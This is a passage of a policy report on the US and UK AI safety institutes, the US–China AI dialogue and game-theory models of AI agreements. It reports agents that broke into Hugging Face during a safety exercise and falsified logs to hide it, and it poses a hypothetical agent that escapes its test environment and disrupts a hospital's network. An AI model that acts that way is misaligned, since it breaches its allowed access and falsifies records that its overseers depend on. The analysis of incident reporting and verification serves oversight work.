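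### Clayton's task force and CAISSI

The centre's second renaming, from CAISI to CAISSI, changed less than its first. The technology it covers stayed the same, because Trump's order on "super intelligence" gives that term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* shows.

Trump's new task force could matter more. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force that reports to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026) reported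 that Trump also wants the force to consult the public, including consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reported that the force had 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the force's report would be due at the start of February 2027. The other leaders Trump named come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI.

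CAISI's place in this arrangement is unclear. On 12 October a White House official told The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Clayton does not appear in that chain of command. The official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. The informal reporting line that emerged in November fits the plan but doesn't confirm that all three moved.

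Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's account of June gives some support to that argument, since CAISI had good testers but nobody had to listen to them. But a testing body that reports privately to political advisers can find it harder to deliver unwelcome results, and outsiders can no longer read its reports to check whether it does. Outsiders cannot read its instructions either, because Cairncross's office has refused to release key documents about the testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them and reached an agreement on the matter in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

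The task force has meanwhile worked with the companies directly. In November it discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, and ways to encourage banks, energy firms and emergency services to report attacks by AI. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* notes that the task force announced no mandatory reporting. On 3 December it met six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary safety accord in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring model safety by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

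Those milestones leave monitoring to the companies' own staff and the auditors they hire. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn had already asked what role government testing would play in such a system, and the White House has not said. His question appears in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a longer copy of the Associated Press story. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures but lacks the government's secret information, so auditing and government testing are poor substitutes for each other.

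### From safety to security in Britain

Britain's Labour government, which had inherited the institute from the Conservatives, renamed it three days after the Paris summit ended. With the new name, the institute paid less attention to bias but kept working on the loss of human control over AI. In March 2025 it opened a £5 million fund offering up to £200,000 per project. *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, from DSIT, the government department that runs the institute, named human oversight of autonomous systems as a priority alongside misuse and the protection of critical systems.

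That work has grown since. By February 2026 the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as their makers intend, had £27 million for about 60 projects. Its backers included the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and Australia's AI safety institute, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have also supported it. AISI tests models from some of these companies, which is a reason to be cautious about its independence, although its red team still reports flaws in their products.

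Funding is the clearest difference between AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The British government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, and the institute spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight*. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026. Transformer says AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, which would put CAISI at 33 people or fewer.

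AISI has also stayed close to the centre of government. By mid-2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and a former official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had served as interim director. Such ties can end when a prime minister leaves, but Andy Burnham, who took office in 2026, chose to build on the institute. In late October his government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would fund the institute for nearly two years at its current rate of spending. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* confirmed that the sum was part of the budget delivered that week.

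Burnham did this without having to overcome a hostile party. Conservative and Labour ministers have all found the institute useful, partly because it gives Britain influence over an industry whose largest companies are elsewhere. The institute's weakness is its access to models, as the American request of September 2026 showed, and British spending cannot fully fix that.

### The international network

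The United States was the network's first chair. At the launch in San Francisco in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes presented a pilot in which they had run the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. The tests covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and how often the model invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a given text. The pilot was meant to improve the tests, since institutes can accept each other's results only if they would get similar ones themselves. It found that small differences in method could change a score.

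Two more exercises followed in 2025. Singapore led one in February that tested whether two openly available models kept their safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. By July the members were testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks.

The published accounts of both 2025 exercises list every member of the network except the United States. Those lists may be incomplete, and American staff may have helped informally. But the United States, which had chaired the launch and helped run the pilot, was no longer visibly part of the shared technical work. At the same time, CAISI was testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models alongside AISI, so the United States seems to have kept cooperating with Britain while doing less with the rest of the network.

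In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. A simpler possible reason is that neither the British nor the American member was still called a safety institute. A technical name also made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, though no official has given that as the motive. None of the ten founding members had left. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) listed Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

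UK AISI now coordinates the network. Its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published ahead of the AI summit in India in February 2026, sets out what members agreed about testing and what they had yet to settle. UK AISI also published the later guidance from Seoul, which is useful if it leads institutes to test in the same way. But guidance requires less of governments than a joint test, because they can endorse good practice without sharing models or secrets or committing many hours of staff time.

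### Preserved or hollowed out?

| Measure | American centre by December 2026 | British institute by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Narrower on safety, with foreign models added | Less on bias, more on misuse and control |
| Leadership | Acting director since July | Director in post, close to ministers |
| Staff | About 33 or fewer in mid-2026, with departures | Roughly 100 in May |
| Budget | $10 million a year, unchanged since 2024/25 | About £66 million a year, with £120 million more promised |
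| Developers | Agreements with five companies, up from two | Broad access, interrupted in September |
| Foreign partners | Still in the network, less visible in joint tests | Coordinates the network |
| Public findings | Model assessments stopped in June | Still publishes research |

The strongest argument that renaming preserved the American institute is that it probably would not have survived under its old name. Trump had cancelled the Biden policy behind it, and Lutnick openly despised what he took the word "safety" to stand for. The new name let the administration claim the institute as its own, and the testers kept their jobs, their budget and their access to models. They then gained access to models from companies that had not signed agreements under Biden. If a future government wants an independent testing body, it will have one with experience and working agreements that would take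 years to rebuild.

Those who think the centre has been hollowed out can accept all of that and still argue that access has little value if the results aren't used. In June the centre tested a model, but the administration decided what to do with the model largely without involving the centre. Transformer also found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may give companies findings that they cannot publish, which weakens the comparison, but the public cannot see what the centre contributes while its reports stay secret.

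The measures support both readings, but for different years. In 2025, the new name and narrower mandate preserved the American institute. The hollowing out began in 2026 and has weakened the centre's leadership, independence and public voice, but its access to models remains largely intact. Losing three senior officials from a staff of about thirty could do lasting harm if nobody replaces them. A permanent director and a return to publishing would be good evidence of recovery, and both are easy to observe. Democratic control of Congress from January 2027 may increase pressure for both.

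The case that the institute has been hollowed out is much weaker in Britain. People who valued its early concern with bias and discrimination have lost something real, but the institute has improved on almost every other measure. The network lies between the two. It has kept all its members through a change of American government and a change of name, which is more than many observers expected after the Paris summit, but its publicly known work in 2026 consists of meetings and guidance. Another joint test that included the Americans would show that the United States still wants to take part in the network's technical work as well as remain a member.

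## Why has the US–China dialogue on AI stopped and restarted?

The British and American institutes survived changes of government, but the first official US–China dialogue on AI met only once, in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. It then lapsed without anyone cancelling it. In September 2026 the Trump administration and Beijing started a new dialogue as part of their trade negotiations. This gave the dialogue senior leadership and more frequent meetings, but also made it easier for a dispute over tariffs or chips to stop it.

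### How the first dialogue lapsed

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation from several Chinese ministries in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry.

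No second round is publicly known. Still, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The commitment did not cover the use of AI in the warning systems that inform that decision, and it gave neither government a way to check on the other.

Biden left office two months later, but his departure does not fully explain the lapse, because the talks had already gone eight months without resuming after Geneva. The two governments had not announced a date for another session or set up a secretariat to arrange one. When the American officials who had run the talks left, their successors could let the dialogue lapse without cancelling a meeting. The nuclear statement was less exposed to this problem because it needed no further meetings, and neither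 government is known to have renounced it.

### The restart in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue", but little about AI was put in writing. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. The leaders' main contribution was to schedule a visit by Xi to Washington in the autumn, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The planned visit gave officials a deadline for finding something to agree on.

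Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning AI talks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries. That explanation flatters Beijing. Another plausible explanation is that an accident that summer gave the two governments a shared problem much more concrete than anything they had discussed in Geneva. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. An accident of that kind could easily cross a border.

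Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade talks, discussed AI in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. Bessent focused on creating an incident channel (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within the trade negotiations (秦, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). The first session therefore took place before the leaders announced the dialogue.

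Moving AI to the trade teams was probably the most important change since Geneva. Those teams had already met eight times, and their leaders could speak directly to Trump and Xi. But the teams specialize in tariffs and finance, and they now handle AI risk in the same negotiations as export controls and mineral supplies.

### What the two governments say they agreed

The White House and Beijing published separate lists of results rather than a joint text. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list.

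| Point | American fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
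| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The lists match closely except in what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry continued to write "AI".

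This difference probably does no harm now, since Washington defines both terms the same way. It could cause trouble once officials have to define an incident. "Super intelligence" suggests a very capable system, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary system could argue that the agreement did not cover it.

Chinese officials have also described points that are in neither the Chinese list nor the American passage on the dialogue. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). On 28 September, the commerce ministry said that Bessent and He would set up the dialogue under the trade mechanism and that the next session would take place before the end of November, according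 to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

The agreement came in the same week as news that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers. Washington was opening a safety dialogue with its main rival while restricting a close ally, but the dialogue required no access to American models. Discussing risks with China was a much smaller concession than handing over an unreleased system, even to an ally.

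### What an incident channel would need

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and it escapes the test environment and enters a Chinese hospital's network. It copies passwords, reads patient records and disrupts the surgery schedule. The hospital's staff can see that the intrusion came from abroad, but they can't tell whether it is the work of a criminal, an intelligence service or a program that no one is directing. The channel is meant to let Washington tell Beijing what happened before Beijing assumes that American intelligence was responsible.

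Washington has to know about the accident first. The company might not have noticed it, especially if the agent falsified logs, as the agents did in the Hugging Face case. If the company did notice, it might prefer to fix the problem quietly and avoid a lawsuit. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Trump's task force had not announced such a rule by November, and neither government's list includes domestic reporting.

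The governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The September negotiators had discussed incidents serious enough to concern national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

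In the hospital case, under Triolo's threshold, Washington would send a warning as soon as it learned of the break-in. Under Chan's, it might wait to see whether patients were harmed, and under the national security threshold it might never send one. A low threshold would produce more false alarms and embarrassing admissions, but it would also give staff on both sides practice. With a very high threshold, they would first use the channel in the middle of a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking", which is easier to form with a lower threshold.

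Bessent and He can lead a dialogue, but each government also needs people who can answer at any hour and read technical evidence such as a hospital's server logs. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. Neither government has publicly named an office for this work. The American candidates include CAISSI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head Trump had replaced by 20 November, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

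The Chinese office would then have to confirm that the message came from the American government. Otherwise a criminal could send a false warning to cause panic, or a false reassurance to delay the hospital's response. Ordinary phone calls and emails are unreliable for this because AI can imitate voices and writing. The two sides could exchange cryptographic keys in advance and agree on a second line for confirming urgent messages. But authentication proves only who sent a message. If an American intelligence agency had broken into the hospital, Washington could send an authenticated message falsely blaming a runaway agent, so Beijing would want some technical evidence it could check for itself.

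That evidence is likely to be sensitive. To help the hospital, Washington might have to describe the software flaw the agent used, which American systems might also have. China might have to reveal which of its networks were affected and how badly. A first message could give only the time of the intrusion, the addresses it came from and the steps needed to stop it, without explaining how the model works. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, but neither has said how it would do so.

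By early December 2026, the two governments had not publicly settled any of these five requirements. They had agreed that a channel should exist, and China's commerce ministry had said who leads the dialogue, where officials might work out the rest. The governments may have settled more in private, but they would at least have to tell companies about any duty to report.

Some incidents would not suit this channel, however well the two sides designed it. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government has little reason to announce its own attack, although it might warn the other side about criminals. Sisson also said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. In a separate step in September, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible,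 so officials will need to know which channel to use when an accident looks like a military act.

### The chip rules and the Shenzhen meeting

The new dialogue faced its first serious strain within two months. On 16 November the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries to get around limits on buying them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

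Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which adds up the power of all the chips involved. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the centre later starts serving such customers.

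Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) called the rule the Trump administration's most significant effort so far to regulate AI exports. Officials will consider data centre applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. But it closes a route that Chinese companies could use to build competitive models without owning the best chips.

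The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI dialogue with He, so the same official was responsible for reassuring Beijing about AI and for limiting its access to the technology. Bessent had told an audience in New York on 10 November that the two countries should "harbour no illusions" about their differences, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

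China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi did not cancel his talks with Trump. He greeted Trump with a hug at the airport, and after the talks the Chinese government said both sides had pledged to cooperate more on AI. The Geneva talks had also involved a dispute over chips, but in 2026 Beijing was willing to discuss AI safety in the same week as a major new restriction.

This is only modest evidence that the dialogue is durable, because Xi had other reasons to go ahead. He was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and the two countries' trade truce was due to run out on 10 January. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so. Cancelling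 would have lost Xi his best chance to argue against the next export-control rule. A session of the AI dialogue held while the trade talks were suspended would be much stronger evidence.

Placing the dialogue under the trade mechanism also exposes it to trade disputes. If China answered the chip rule by restricting mineral exports and Washington then broke off the trade talks, the AI sessions might stop because the same people run both. Disputes over other issues could also interrupt the dialogue. China suspended military and climate channels in 2022 during a dispute over Taiwan. Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen, and asked the United States to avoid "major disruptions" to relations.

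### A relationship between two men

At the start of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He was speaking on camera to a host who had just flattered him, so the remark should not be read as policy. It was also untrue, since a chip rule took effect that day. The agencies of Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who were sitting beside Trump, had helped draft the rule.

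Still, the remark describes how the two governments have run the relationship in 2026. The visit to Washington set the deadline for the AI agreement, and the next exchange was expected around Shenzhen. If officials meet because the leaders are friends, the meetings may not continue after either man leaves office. Trump has about two years left, while Xi faces no legal limit on his terms as president, so Trump is more likely to leave first.

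Trump's successor would inherit a name for the dialogue, two lists of results and perhaps some unpublished working papers. That is more than Biden's officials left behind, but it would be easy to ignore. The successor might even want to drop the dialogue if it had become known as Trump's personal arrangement with Xi. Beijing has an incentive to seek concessions while Trump is still in office, and the future benefits of restraint count for less as his departure gets closer.

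A working incident channel could change this, because the officials who ran it would normally stay in their posts when a president left. They would know their counterparts and have records of past warnings. A new president would then have to shut down something useful, whereas Trump in 2025 could simply not revive the Geneva talks.

Trump's friendship with Xi may be tested well before the next presidential election. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group said they were signalling that they would press for strict controls on high-end chips. The friendship cannot prevent that, but Trump can decide how firmly his officials enforce the rules.

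### Did the November exchange take place?

It is unclear whether the dialogue held the session promised for November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practice on testing advanced models before release. The leaders discussed AI, and Xi called for closer coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's report does not mention a session of the dialogue or the incident channel.

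Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that China's commerce ministry announced on 19 November that the Board of Trade, which also came out of the year's summits, had held its first meeting by video six days earlier. The ministry had also publicised the first AI session in September. It appears not to have announced a second, which suggests that none had taken place by 19 November, though the officials could have met later in the month or kept the meeting private. The governments might also count the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange, since the American fact sheet did not specify who would take part.

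Two American claims after Shenzhen went further than the Chinese account. On 20 November Trump, who had been reluctant to add guardrails on AI in September, announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but he gave no details or date. The same day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He then said more narrowly that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

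If both governments accept Bessent's account, the commitment goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the commitment did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The difference between "any" decision and a "major" operation would matter greatly to armed forces that use AI to select targets or intercept missiles. For now, the narrower Biden–Xi statement is firmer because the White House wrote it down.

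The next occasion for progress is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In September Trump and Xi said they intended to attend each other's summits, but Trump later said only that China would be represented in some way, according to RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?*. By 5 December he was saying that Xi himself would come, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). He also told Fox News that the two would meet in Miami, according to Vesti's *Трамп*. The Interfax and Vesti reports rely on Trump's word and cite no confirmation from Beijing.

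### How much more is attainable

Triolo and others think an incident channel could remain useful when tension rises. His argument is persuasive because the two governments need little trust in each other to want a warning. In the hospital case, China would benefit from learning quickly that no one had ordered the attack, and the United States from avoiding retaliation for an accident. Both benefits grow as relations get worse, as long as someone still answers and the other side believes the message.

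Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more doubtful. He told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. The United States leads in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so each side will suspect that a proposed restraint is meant to slow it down. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University also expected no substantive change from summit diplomacy, though he considered Shenzhen the friendliest Trump–Xi meeting of the year.

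These views are compatible. McGuire himself thinks that talking can help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, and Triolo was describing a warning system rather than joint control of the technology. A channel may last because it commits the two governments to so little. Shared limits on training or deploying models would be much harder, since each government would have to verify what the other's companies were doing and accept a possible loss of advantage.

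Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the most realistic aim for the US–China talks was to discuss how each country sees the risks of AI and what it can do about them at home. The two governments could also exchange contact details and send a test message with little effort. Neither step would need another summit, and a failed test would at least show them what to fix before a real accident.

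## When do shared interests hold an agreement together?

An incident channel between Washington and Beijing requires little of either government, so both can easily gain from keeping it. Stronger agreements are harder to sustain because a government that has promised restraint may gain more by breaking its promise while the other side keeps to it, and it knows the other side faces the same temptation. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, shows when the value of future cooperation outweighs that temptation. Its standard model fits a bargain between rivals such as the United States and China much better than it fits American–British testing, in which only one side has the AI models.

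### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two governments agree that their companies will not train AI models beyond a certain level until safety research has caught up. Each year, each government either keeps the agreement or secretly lets its companies go past that level. Each government therefore has four possible results, which theorists label T, R, P and S.

| | The other government keeps the agreement | The other government breaks it |
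|---|---|---|
| This government keeps it | R (reward) = 3 | S (sucker's payoff) = 0 |
| This government breaks it | T (temptation) = 5 | P (punishment) = 1 |

The numbers are invented, but their order, T > R > P > S, makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a single year, each government does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps the agreement and 1 instead of 0 if the other breaks it. Both therefore break it and get 1, although both would have got 3 by keeping it.

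Repetition can change this. Suppose both governments keep the agreement until one breaks it, after which neither cooperates again. If δ is the discount factor, keeping the agreement for good is worth R/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings T once and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

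δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a government gains in the year it cheats, and the bottom is how much its payoff falls once the punishment starts. With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If the temptation rises from 5 to 9, the threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75. A government also has to consider the chance that the agreement will soon stop mattering. If it values next year at 0.95 of this one but sees only a 60 per cent chance that the agreement will still be relevant, its effective discount factor is 0.57, which is above the first threshold but below the second.

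Several features of AI could raise the temptation to cheat. A model that speeds up AI research helps its owner build the next one, so a short period of cheating could produce a lasting lead. Developers also use models internally before outsiders see them, which gives a violator more time before detection. In the version of the game in Fearon (1998), *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, a violator keeps collecting its gain until the other side detects the violation and responds. Cooperation then requires the discount factor over that whole delay to be at least the same fraction. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, cooperation survives a delay of about six and a half years when T is 5, but less than three years when T is 9.

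Fear of an unrestrained race, by contrast, makes cooperation easier to sustain. If both governments thought that such a race would be a disaster worth −5 a year to each of them, the threshold would fall to 2/10, or 0.2, and even quite impatient governments could cooperate.

### Suspension and repair

Permanent punishment makes the algebra simple, but it gives up every future benefit after one breach. A temporary suspension can also deter cheating if it lasts long enough. With the original numbers and a discount factor of 0.9, a party that cheats gains 2 in the first year, then loses 2 in each year of suspension because it gets 1 instead of 3. One year of suspension is too short, because the loss has a present value of 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, which is less than the gain. A second year adds 0.81 × 2, bringing the total loss to 3.42, which is enough to deter cheating. If the temptation payoff were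 9, the suspension would have to last four years.

Suspending cooperation and later resuming it can therefore be part of how an agreement works. But the government that suspends cooperation also loses 2 a year, so it will want to resume early. If the other side expects it to resume after one year, the threat of a two-year suspension has no effect.

These calculations also assume that each government can see what the other did. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter dropped that assumption in a 1984 study of cartels, groups of firms that agree to limit output and keep prices high. The firms see the market price but not each other's output, so they can't tell whether a low price was caused by cheating or by a fall in demand. Ignoring low prices would make cheating safe, so when the price falls far enough, the firms compete fully for a while before returning to the agreement. These price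 wars occur even though nobody has cheated.

Economists have since applied the idea to tariffs, as Bown (2002) notes. In Chisik's version, economic shocks can set off periodic trade wars between countries that all want to keep their agreement. George Downs and David Rocke used similar reasoning about arms control and trade treaties. Under an AI agreement, inspectors who notice a jump in electricity use at a data centre might not know whether it comes from forbidden training or a busy month for customers.

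False alarms are a good reason to prefer temporary punishment. Without false alarms, lasting cooperation in the example is worth 30 to each government. If each year of cooperation carries a one in ten chance of a false alarm, that value drops to about 20.5 when an alarm ends cooperation for good, but only to about 27.1 when it brings a two-year suspension. Under the two-year suspension, governments still don't gain by cheating as long as they reliably catch it.

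A neutral third party can reduce the damage further. Park (2009), in *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, studied countries that each receive their own imperfect signs of a violation. Park found that when those signs are fairly accurate, an impartial opinion from the World Trade Organization lets countries use smaller punishments aimed at one side, so they can tolerate fewer suspected violations and cooperate more. Neither the American–British memorandum nor the US–China dialogue is known to have such a third party.

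A good record of compliance with one agreement can also be a poor guide to whether states would comply with a deeper one. According to Fearon's summary, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that states make agreements only as deep as they expect to be able to enforce. If the incident channel lasts for ten years, that will therefore be weak evidence that Washington and Beijing could sustain a limit on training.

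### Models of AI agreements

The repeated game treats every year as identical, which is a poor assumption for a technology that changes so quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, instead models two countries that agree to pause advanced AI development for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower starts six months behind the leader. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances and succeeds gets 3.2, but if monitors catch it in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0.

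Cheating is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent. This is the same fraction as in the repeated game, but it applies to the chance of detection instead of the discount factor.

Computing power keeps growing during the pause, which makes cheating harder to catch in time. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that cheats after two years needs only 5.7. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive and more expensive, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's baseline numbers, they reach that limit at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. A one-month delay in restarting development brings the end forward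 to month 14.8.

Similar rivals have more trouble reaching an agreement. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. A commitment by both countries to carry out the same safety research, with verification, makes the pause safer and more valuable, and extends the original agreement to month 25.5.

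Gan chose the model's values and says that no evidence guides them, so these dates are not forecasts. Even when the threat works as intended, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. In the model, a very dangerous race can also make an agreement harder to enforce. If a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, a leader that discovers cheating would rather stay paused than join it, so its threat to restart isn't believable for the first six months.

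*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning the race. States could quite suddenly break a treaty that relies on verification. But if the others learned of the breach almost at once, the defector would gain little unless it could finish a decisive action within hours.

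Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and once the leading model gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The result depends on how dangerous a race would be:

| Danger of a race | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent joint restraint |
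| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or restraint |
| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint, but not unconditional racing |

Here α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, β measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers that profit, and g is the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible development. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that limit themselves to its pace then give up less growth. Hidden progress has the opposite effect. Over part of the middle range, restraint lasts only if each firm learns soon enough what the other has built. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may apply to the United States and China, though governments want more than profit.

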